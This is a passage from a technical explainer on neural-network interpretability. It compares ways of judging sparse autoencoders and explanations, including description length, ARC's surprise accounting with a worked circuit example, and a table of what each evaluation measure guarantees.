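A separate direction for the combination is worthwhile only if the combination is common enough.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same squared error, those with many active directions learned small fragments, and the sparsest ones learned almost complete digits. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes. They have not shown that description length selects equally sensible features in a language model.

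In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a similar analysis on vision-model dictionaries whose units are small blocks of directions. Reconstruction error can't settle how large the blocks should be, because on its own it favors large ones. When they compared description lengths on DINOv3, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

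### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural network behavior, proposes a related measure. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Every free choice in an explanation, and every coincidence it includes, takes bits to describe. If the behavior would still be unlikely given the explanation, describing the behavior takes more bits.

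ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing patterns in the circuit reduces it:

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
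| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete because it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, since it takes 15 bits to describe and explains about 15. A larger dictionary could have the same problem if its extra directions take as many bits to describe as they save.

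Surprise accounting differs from describing the output as briefly as possible. "Always output TRUE" is a very short description that reproduces this circuit's output, but it doesn't explain why these gates produce that result.

ARC's *AlgZoo* uses the measure to define full understanding. An explanation must estimate the model's performance from the model's structure, and its total surprise must not exceed the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the model. That number is at most the number of bits in the weights.

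ARC's explanation of a 10-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers takes about 40 bits, 22 of which account for two pairs of coefficients that happen to agree to within one part in 2,048. ARC considers this plausibly a full understanding of the network. ARC also more or less understands a similar network with 32 parameters.

ARC studied a network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons that is correct 95.3% of the time. It worked out what 5 of the neurons compute and used the idea to build a more accurate network by hand. But it could not use those features to adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy, partly because it had not accounted for the errors in its approximations. If explaining a model requires estimating its accuracy from the explanation, a list of correct features is not enough.

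Current dictionaries would also have trouble meeting the limit on length. SAEs of the size in the GPT-2 example, one for each of the model's 12 layers, would contain about 461 million numbers in their encoders and decoders, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. Unless most of those numbers can be compressed or derived from the model's weights, the explanation is longer than the model. But measuring length is partly a matter of judgment. For example, counting an OR gate as one bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely.

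### Which description should be short?

A short description of activations can be a bad description of computation, like the memorized feature in Olah's example.

Part of the problem is that a network and its SAE discard information by different criteria. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats both as compression problems. A network layer compresses its input while limiting the harm to task performance, whereas an SAE compresses the layer's activations while limiting the squared error.

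Bushnaq and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should aim for a short description of the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into outputs. SAEs and other sparse dictionaries instead shorten the list of active directions and their strengths. VPD shortens the list of important parts of the weights, together with the parts themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the length of the parameters used on an input as only a proxy for the length of the computation's description, and they know of no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

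They apply the same standard to their own circuits, which are graphs of how strongly each part influences others. Nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph without also running the original model, whereas a full explanation would be an algorithm that runs by itself. Splicing falls short in a similar way, because the original later layers still compute the output and nobody counts their length as part of the explanation.

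### What a perfect score would mean

A claim about a dictionary should at least state the layer, the number of active directions, the text and the original loss. For example, an SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B used 64 active directions and raised the cross-entropy from 2.73 to 2.81 nats on 17,931 predictions. A reader can convert those numbers to another scale, but can't convert "99% of the loss recovered".

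The table sets out the most that each measure could establish.

| Measure | What a perfect score guarantees | What it leaves open | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The reconstruction equals the activation, so every later use of it gives the same result | Whether the directions are the model's own features, and how the model computes the activation | The evaluation text |
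| Cross-entropy increase, or loss recovered | The spliced model predicts the text as well as the original on average | Whether individual predictions match | The evaluation text and the tokens that actually came next |
| Compute-equivalent loss | The spliced model has the same average loss as the original | Whether individual predictions match | The evaluation text, with a training curve or scaling law for comparison |
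| KL divergence | Both models make identical predictions at every position tested | Whether the activations and the steps between them match | The evaluation text, whatever token came next |
| Accuracy kept on a task | The spliced model gets as many answers right | Whether it gets the same answers right, and for the same reasons | Prompts for that task |
| Agreement under interventions, including a change in which layers are replaced | Both models respond in the same way to every change tested | How they respond to other changes | The evaluation text and the chosen changes |
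| Description length | There is no perfect score, only the shortest description found at a chosen tolerance | Whether a shorter one exists, and whether it matches the computation | The encoded text, including how much of it there is |
| Surprise accounting | The explanation accounts for the model's performance with no more surprise than the optimization behind it | Other behaviors, and whether everyone would count the bits in the same way | A stated distribution, such as random sequences of numbers |
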